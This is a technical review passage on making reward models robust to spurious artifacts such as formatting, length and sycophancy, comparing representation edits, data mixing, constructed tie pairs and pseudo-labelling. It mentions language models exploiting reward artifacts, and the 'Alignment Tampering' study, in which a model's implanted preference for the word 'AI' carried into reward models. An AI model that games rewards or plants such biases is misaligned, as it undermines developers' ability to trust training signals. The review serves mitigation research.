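A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state with a few active features, which provide a finer set of directions to edit. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether editing these features can stop small changes in wording from reversing a reward model's choice. For one type of change, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the reward until the ranking flipped. For another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

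The first remedy finds the features whose activity rises most when the text is altered, then suppresses them in the hidden state. The second leaves the hidden state alone and adds a learned correction to the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + v^\top\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(z(x,y)\big) + b$$

Here $z$ contains the features' activations, LayerNorm standardises their scale, and $v$ and $b$ are learned. The correction is trained to restore the right ranking on altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. Both remedies require pairs in both original and altered form.

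The table gives results for Skywork's 4B Qwen model on pairs from Anthropic Harmless. The researchers selected pairs that the model ranked correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, so the unedited model scores 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the altered ones.

| Alteration | Remedy | Unaltered pairs | Altered pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 100% | 0% | 83.0% |
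| Paraphrase | Suppression | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| Paraphrase | Correction | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Added phrases | Suppression | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Added phrases | Correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Suppression lowered this model's RewardBench 2 score by more than 20 points, possibly because of poor reconstruction rather than the loss of the suppressed features. Suppression replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the researchers trained the autoencoder only on Anthropic's data, so it may reconstruct mathematics or other unfamiliar text badly. The score fell by almost the same amount whichever features they suppressed, as we would expect if reconstruction were the cause. Running the model on the reconstructed hidden state with no features suppressed would test this directly. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting only the chosen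 features from the original hidden state.

The correction worked well for added phrases but restored only a third of the paraphrased pairs. It also did little to improve general judgement. Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, scored 27.8% on RewardBench 2 before the correction and between 27.4% and 36.2% after it, depending on the data used. A narrow reward model can become more resistant to a particular artifact and still judge other subjects badly.

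### Building a reward head on selected features

Developers can also build a reward model on sparse-autoencoder features from the start. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) freeze a language model and train a small reward head on a few of its features. They count how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected responses, then keep the 128 most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. The head's input is the hidden state's component along each of the 256 features' directions.

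The SparseRM study trained separate models on TruthfulQA (a dataset about common misconceptions), PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of adversarial conversations, with about 1,000 pairs each. SparseRM was the most accurate method on TruthfulQA and beat most of the alternatives on the other two, while training less than 1% as many parameters. The comparison tested each model on held-out pairs from its own source, so it doesn't measure how well the models work on other sources.

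SparseRM selects features that separate chosen from rejected responses, and an artifact does this too, so there is little reason to expect good transfer. In the earlier example at $q=0.85$, the heading appears in 85% of chosen and 15% of rejected responses, a difference of 70 points. The difference for the correct answer is 60 points, so SparseRM would rank the heading above the correct answer. The method could help against artifacts if someone read the descriptions of the 256 features and deleted the irrelevant ones before training the head.

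Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make this kind of editing possible after training. Their reward is a weighted sum of feature activities, $r=\sum_i w_i z_i$, so setting $w_i$ to zero removes feature $i$'s contribution without changing the reward for responses in which the feature is inactive. In a case study on safety features, changing a few weights shifted rewards on the targeted data with little effect on the rest. They trained the model only on Skywork's collection of 80,000 preference pairs. Deleting a feature may not remove an artifact completely, because other features can also represent it.

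### Reusable edits with BiasReducer

BiasReducer stores edits for several common biases and chooses among them for each new dataset. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, start from a fixed list of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. The method works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between chosen and rejected hidden states, with one feature reserved for each attribute. Measured differences, such as word counts, and controlled rewrites teach each feature its meaning.
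2. For each attribute $a$, compute the covariance $C_a$ between the hidden state and the attribute's feature, and edit the reward head along that direction:

$$w_a = w - \lambda_a\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

3. Choose the $\lambda_a$ that changes the rewards most without lowering validation accuracy on the original preference data by more than a set amount.
4. On a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each edit changes the rewards. Apply the highest-ranked edits, up to four by default.

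When $\lambda_a=1$, step 2 is null-space projection with a different way of finding the direction. Using the covariance direction raised accuracy by 6.0 to 15.7 points on three benchmarks, while using the autoencoder's own direction for each feature raised it by only about half a point on each. A feature can therefore detect an attribute well even if its direction works poorly for removing that attribute.

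The next table gives average accuracy for five released reward models. "Retraining" means further training on altered preference pairs.

| Benchmark | Original | Retraining | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

On Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of human votes that go against superficial style, the largest gain only brings the models from well below chance to about chance. The edits removed a misleading preference but did not add a reliable one. All three benchmarks contain many pairs in which superficial attributes mislead, so any reduction in the models' reliance on those attributes raises scores. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the edits reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs, where a longer or better formatted answer may be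 better.

Two of the five reward models are GRM models, trained with a text-generation loss to preserve general features. They scored only 48.9% and 50.9% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and BiasReducer raised these scores by 5.2 and 13.0 points. The models had evidently relied on style despite the text-generation loss.

The edits also helped in reinforcement learning. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two language models with GRPO against an original and an edited reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the answers. With the edited reward, answers were less sycophantic and 8% to 14% shorter. Quality was slightly higher for one language model (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and the same for the other.

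Choosing edits requires only unlabelled responses from the target, and 100 examples per subset usually gave the same choice as the full data. But without labels, the method can detect that a reward depends on an attribute, not determine whether it should. On medical questions, for instance, it might remove a preference for hedging that doctors would share. It also cannot remove an artifact that isn't on its list, such as the style of one of the source's generators, unless the developer adds it and supplies suitable rewrites.

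### The PRISM regulariser

The PRISM regulariser, which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset, discourages listed shortcuts while the reward model trains. Ye, Zheng and Zhang describe it in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. For each response they measure features $\Phi_j$ such as length, variety of vocabulary and tone, and GPT-4o scores others, including sycophancy and creativity. The loss for a pair is

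$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\Phi_j(x,y^+)-\Phi_j(x,y^-)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, $\omega_j$ sets how quickly a difference counts as large, and the correlations are computed over a training batch.

$K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when those features differ. Subtracting it gives more weight in training to pairs that cannot be ranked by shortcut features. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. At a reward difference of 1, a pair with matching features has about 7% more influence than it would without the subtraction.

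The last term pushes the correlation between the reward and each feature towards zero, which can overcorrect. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, because fuller answers are often better. A reward equal to quality would then have a correlation of 0.5 with length. To bring that to zero, the model must subtract half a point for each unit of length, so a long answer scores lower than an equally good short one. The features also include helpfulness, which most developers want a reward model to favour.

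The trained model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for a GRM model and 84.7% for an ordinary reward model from RLHFlow, the project that assembled the training data. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, and the next best model averaged 70.1%. But it scored only 46.9% on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse response, while several other models exceeded 50%. If the method had removed the influence of style, the model should have done best on these pairs.

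### Evidence for models trained on one source

| Method | What the developer must know or have | What it can damage | Tested on models trained on one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Examples that differ only in the artifact | Real preferences along the same direction, and the scale of rewards | No, on five released models |
| Suppressing or correcting features | Pairs in original and altered form, and a sparse autoencoder | General accuracy, if a reconstruction replaces the hidden state | Not as a transfer test between preference datasets |
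| SparseRM | Which selected features are artifacts, if it is to remove any | Information outside the selected features | Yes, but compared on pairs from the same source |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes, with measurements and rewrites | Attributes that people value on the target | No, on five released models |
| PRISM regulariser | A list of shortcuts and a way to score them | Real preferences that correlate with a shortcut | No, on a mixture of eight datasets |

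In Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, the reward heads all used the same frozen hidden states, so some change to the HH-RLHF head's weights would have closed its transfer gap on UltraFeedback. But removing a few named directions changes the weights in only a few of several thousand dimensions. To estimate how much of a transfer gap edits to the head could close, a developer can train a new linear head on a small set of labelled target pairs. If that head, trained on enough pairs, does no better than the original, no edit to the head is likely to help.

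To test whether a known artifact contributes to the transfer gap, the developer can remove its direction from the reward model's representation and measure accuracy on another dataset before and after. For example, the model could be trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. As a control, the developer can remove random directions that change the rewards by the same amount. If removing the artifact's direction reduces the gap and removing the random ones does not, the artifact caused the part of the gap that disappeared.

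## Changing the training data instead

Changing the training data can show which of a reward model's features are artifacts, information that the source's labels lack and that changing how the model represents text does not add. A developer can mix several sources, add pairs that break the correlation between an artifact and quality, or label data from the target domain.

### Mixing sources and generators

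Mixing data sources works when an artifact predicts the label in one source but not in the others. In the earlier example, the chosen response is correct 80% of the time and has the heading 85% of the time. Suppose a second source has the same preference for correctness, but its headings are unrelated to the label. If a share $s$ of the pairs comes from the second source, the chosen response has the heading in $0.85 - 0.35s$ of all pairs. Correctness outweighs the heading once that fraction falls below 80%, which happens when more than a seventh of the pairs come from the second source. An equal mixture reduces the heading's weight from 1.735 to 0.731, but the heading still raises the reward, so a language model trained against the reward could still exploit it.

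This calculation assumes that the reward model applies one rule to all prompts. If a pair's source can be predicted from its prompt, the model can keep rewarding headings on prompts like those from the first source. Mixing response generators on the same prompts prevents this, although pooling generators brought only small gains in Curci and colleagues' experiment.

Mixing preference datasets cannot remove an artifact that they share. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) used a mixture of eight preference datasets, and the chosen response was still the longer one in about 60% of pairs. UltraFeedback supplied over 40% of the pairs listed in the paper, so the mixture also drew heavily on one source.

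New prompts do not help either if the same model keeps writing the responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to include the word "AI" in its better answers. In pairs where only one response contained the word, the labels favoured that response 99.7% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with "AI" in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Hahm and colleagues then built preference datasets with prompts from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and best-of-n selection increased the use of the word on all three.

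Mixing datasets can cancel out real preferences as well as artifacts. If one source's annotators favour refusals as often as another's reject them, an equal mixture gives refusals no weight, and the model serves neither group. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) reports a case where mixing hurt. It added five open datasets to the training data of a reward model for text and images, with and without curating them first.

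| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| With uncurated datasets | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| With curated datasets | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

Doubling the data without curation lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points but raised accuracy on one benchmark by 8.2, possibly because some of the added data resembled it. A developer who tested only on that benchmark would have concluded that mixing worked. The curated set was almost as large, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

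Mixing preference datasets need not reduce accuracy much on each one. Liu, Shen and colleagues sampled evenly from the five datasets they had used for HAF. Standard reward models trained on the mixture came closer to the accuracy of separately trained ones than DPO models did, and the DPO models were clearly worse on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic Helpful. All the test pairs came from the same five datasets, so the experiment does not show whether mixing improves accuracy on other datasets.

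Two studies allow a rough comparison of one source with eight on an outside benchmark, RewardBench. Both trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to read two responses together and pick the better one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used their eight-source mixture, while Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used UltraFeedback alone. Average accuracy was almost the same, 80.6% with eight sources and 81.2% with one. The mixture gave better results on reasoning (94.6% against 85.9%), probably because it included a large reasoning dataset, but worse results on difficult chat questions (51.5% against 63.6%). The studies differed in their training settings, but the comparison suggests that mixing sources adds subjects more reliably than it removes artifacts.

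Developers still mix sources routinely. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a pool of about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, covering general conversation, mathematics and code. Each code pair consists of a working program and a version with a deliberate bug. The pairs' creators removed comments that mentioned the bug so that a model could not use them to find it.

### Pairs that isolate quality or the artifact

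The code pairs are an example of constructed data, which can break the link between an artifact and the label directly. Take the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and a source pair in which the correct answer also has a heading. A developer can build two more pairs from it:

| Pair | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source pair | Heading, "100 °C" | No heading, "90 °C" | First is better |
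| Only quality differs | Heading, "100 °C" | Heading, "90 °C" | First is better |
| Only the artifact differs | Heading, "100 °C" | No heading, "100 °C" | Tie |

The first two pairs use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, training averages the loss over both possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the rewards are equal. The loss is 1.03 when the heading's weight is 1.735, so training lowers that weight.

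In the worked example, 18 such ties for every 100 source pairs are enough for correctness to decide every ranking. With as many ties as source pairs, the heading's weight falls to 0.58, against 1.23 for correctness. Correctness would also decide every ranking with about 65 pairs that differ only in quality per 100 source pairs, but the heading's weight would rise to 2.48, leaving more for a language model to exploit.

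Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed adding ties of this kind. Their analysis shows that ties reduce the weight of the artifact without weakening what the model learns about quality, in the case of a linear model with small reward differences.

### RRM and Crome

RRM, the method Liu, Xiong and colleagues developed, builds new pairs from responses already in the dataset. It labels a response to the prompt as better than a response to some other prompt, and labels two responses to other prompts as a tie. The developer does not need to know what the artifacts are.

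These rules produce 14 new pairs for every original one. The researchers scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2, which increased the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose by 14 points, while accuracy on reasoning fell by four. When the reward model chose the best of 64 responses, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

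The ties contributed little to these gains. Language models trained on the reward model's choices had a corrected win rate of 52.5% with the ties and 51.7% without them. A reward model can satisfy such ties by giving every off-topic response the same low score while still rewarding headings in on-topic responses.

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, adds training pairs whose answers differ in quality. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. Crome also adds ties by attaching an unrelated question to two responses. The researchers kept only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone.

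| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

These gains come from training on a single source and testing on an outside benchmark, so they are more relevant to transfer than RRM's original results. However, most of Crome's advantage over RRM with Gemma-2-9B came from safety questions, where it scored 84.1% against RRM's 73.1%. It scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions.

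Crome also brings in outside knowledge, because it relies on Gemini's judgment of what counts as better. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter, and Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points. They take this as evidence that the method matters more than the rewriter's knowledge. But Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model it helped to train, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the method from that of the rewriter's knowledge.

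Ties mattered more for Crome than for RRM, since every version of Crome with ties beat the version without them. Ties with unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. But on reWordBench, which rewords responses without changing their meaning, the best ties paired the chosen response with a rejected one rewritten to have equally good content.

### DynaCF

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses to decide how much each source pair should count, without adding any labels. Simple rules change the chosen response's formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. If $m$ is the original reward difference and $m_k$ the difference after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

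$$s = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m-m_k| + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[m_k<0]\Big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s)$$

The second term adds a penalty $\mu$ whenever an edit makes the rejected response score higher. If removing a heading lowers the reward difference from 1.2 to 1.0, the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If the difference falls to −0.3 instead, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. Training multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by its weight and recomputes the weights as the model changes.

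The experiments used HelpSteer3 as the only source:

| Base model | Method | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 69.0% | 41.3% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 72.2% | 49.8% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

The gains are largest on hard pairs and almost vanish for the larger model on RewardBench 2.

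When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the pair weights only once, before training, RM-Bench accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of the ordinary model. The worked example shows why fixed weights can fail even when they come from a trained model. That model relies so strongly on headings that every pair whose chosen response has one would get a weight of 0.1. The remaining pairs would then have the most influence on training, and the new model would penalise headings, with a weight of −0.57 on them. If the pair weights are updated throughout training, the model's weight on headings settles at about 0.66 (leaving out the penalty $\mu$), and correctness decides the rankings.

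The sensitivity is an absolute difference in reward, so it also grows with the scale of the rewards. A developer whose model produces larger rewards would have to adjust the formula, or most pairs with any valid edit could end up at the minimum weight.

### Selective Tie Learning

Ties differ in how much they teach. The gradient of the tie loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\tfrac12\tanh(\Delta/2)$, so a tie whose responses already have equal rewards changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose a small number of useful ties:

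1. Train a model on the source pairs alone.
2. Copy each chosen response and change only the artifact, which gives a pool of candidate ties.
3. Score every candidate with the trained model and keep those with the largest reward differences.
4. Train a new model from the start on the source pairs and the selected ties.

They tested the method on two tasks in which the artifact's correlation with the label reverses after training. One was a version of the hotel task described earlier. In the other, safe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF usually had more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, selecting the ties instead of choosing them at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% on emojis. These results are for language models trained with DPO. A small reward model trained on artificial data gained about 7.5 points.

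In both tasks the researchers knew the artifact and could change it exactly. With natural responses, choosing the pairs with the largest reward differences could favour faulty ties, where the two responses actually differ in quality. If an edit accidentally deletes a correct figure along with a heading, a good reward model will score the two versions very differently, and the method will select that pair and teach the model to ignore the missing figure. Developers should read a sample of the selected ties before training on them.

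Ties that annotators declare between two natural responses are also riskier than constructed ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) found that adding such pairs to standard DPO reduced performance on translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this drop.

### Labelling data from the target

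Labels from the target's annotators address every cause of a transfer gap, including differences in what people want. Even a few labels can matter if they cover the right pairs, as Movva and colleagues showed by relabelling refusals in Arena.

A strong language model can provide labels more cheaply. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this approach, called pseudo-labelling, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. The domain shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and from SHP's engineering forum to its cooking forum. Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses to prompts from the target domains. The researchers labelled these responses as chosen and the dataset's original responses as rejected.

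They studied the trained language models and did not measure a reward model's accuracy on target pairs. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the response of a trained Llama-3.1-8B to the human-written one. PPO and GRPO used a separate reward model, while SFT and DPO did not.

| Training method | News: source data | News: pseudo-labels | Cooking: source data | Cooking: pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
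| SFT | 36.1% | 83.4% | 60.1% | 76.0% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 78.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Most of the improvement probably comes from imitating a stronger model. SFT, which uses only the 70-billion-parameter model's responses and no preferences, did best on news and cooking. Training on a tenth of the pseudo-labelled news data worked equally well (83.7% for SFT).

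This way of making pairs would be a poor choice for a reward model, because authorship alone separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. It would be safer to have the strong model judge pairs of responses from the same set of generators, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. The reward model would then learn the judge's preferences, which a developer should check against a small sample of human labels.

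Pseudo-labelling also made the language models' output much more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning. Diversity was 0.06 to 0.07 after preference training on pseudo-labels with DPO and similar methods, compared with 0.23 after DPO on source data. A measure of variety in wording fell from about 0.86 to 0.51. This may be acceptable for factual summaries, but best-of-n selection gains little when the candidates are nearly the same.

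### Costs, and studies that compare both approaches

Some representation methods need as much knowledge of the artifact as constructed pairs do. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train an additional network to predict an attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's hidden states. They then train the reward model to make that prediction harder. The method, DIR, can remove nonlinear dependence on the attribute, but it requires measuring the attribute for every pair. Like the PRISM regulariser, it can also overcorrect, whereas a constructed pair labelled as a tie only trains the model to ignore length when the content is the same.

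| Approach | What it needs besides the source pairs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss | Nothing | A second loss during training |
| ANCHOR | Nothing | About 14% more training time |
| DIAL | Unlabelled target responses | Adversarial training, which can be unstable |
| DIR | A measurement of the artifact for every pair | Training an additional network |
| Mixing sources | Other labelled datasets | Curation and longer training |
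| RRM | Nothing | More than three times as many training examples |
| Crome | A language model that can rewrite answers | Writing, checking and filtering new pairs |
| DynaCF | Rules for editing style without changing content | Scoring edited responses throughout training |
| Selective Tie Learning | A known artifact and a reliable way to change it | A second training run |
| Labelling target data | Target responses, and annotators or a strong model | Labelling, and checking the labels |

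Constructing data can take little work when the developer is correcting an existing reward model. To reduce the biases their explainer found, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add each bias to rejected responses and checked the results with a second call. This produced 528 to 811 targeted pairs for each of three reward models.

Wu and Choudhury's DIAL experiments are the clearest comparison between a representation method and using target labels, with the same source and target for both. Using target labels worked no better than DIAL on translated posts but far better on essays.

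No published study seems to compare a representation method with mixed sources or constructed pairs by training on one preference dataset and testing on another. Two studies come close. Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, which gives the reward model separate heads for quality and length, on the same training data. Language models trained with RRM's choices had a higher length-corrected win rate than those trained with ODIN's (52.5% against 48.3%) but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench (8.31 against 8.39 out of 10). On data with an implanted bias, Hahm and colleagues tried several remedies, including RRM and InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's internal representation. None fully removed the bias without making the responses worse.

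Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR, and Liu, Miao and colleagues tested DynaCF, on the same model (Qwen3-8B) with HelpSteer3 as the source. The two studies used different labels and test sets, so their results aren't directly comparable. Training with each method on HelpSteer3's gold labels and testing on Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback would provide a direct comparison.
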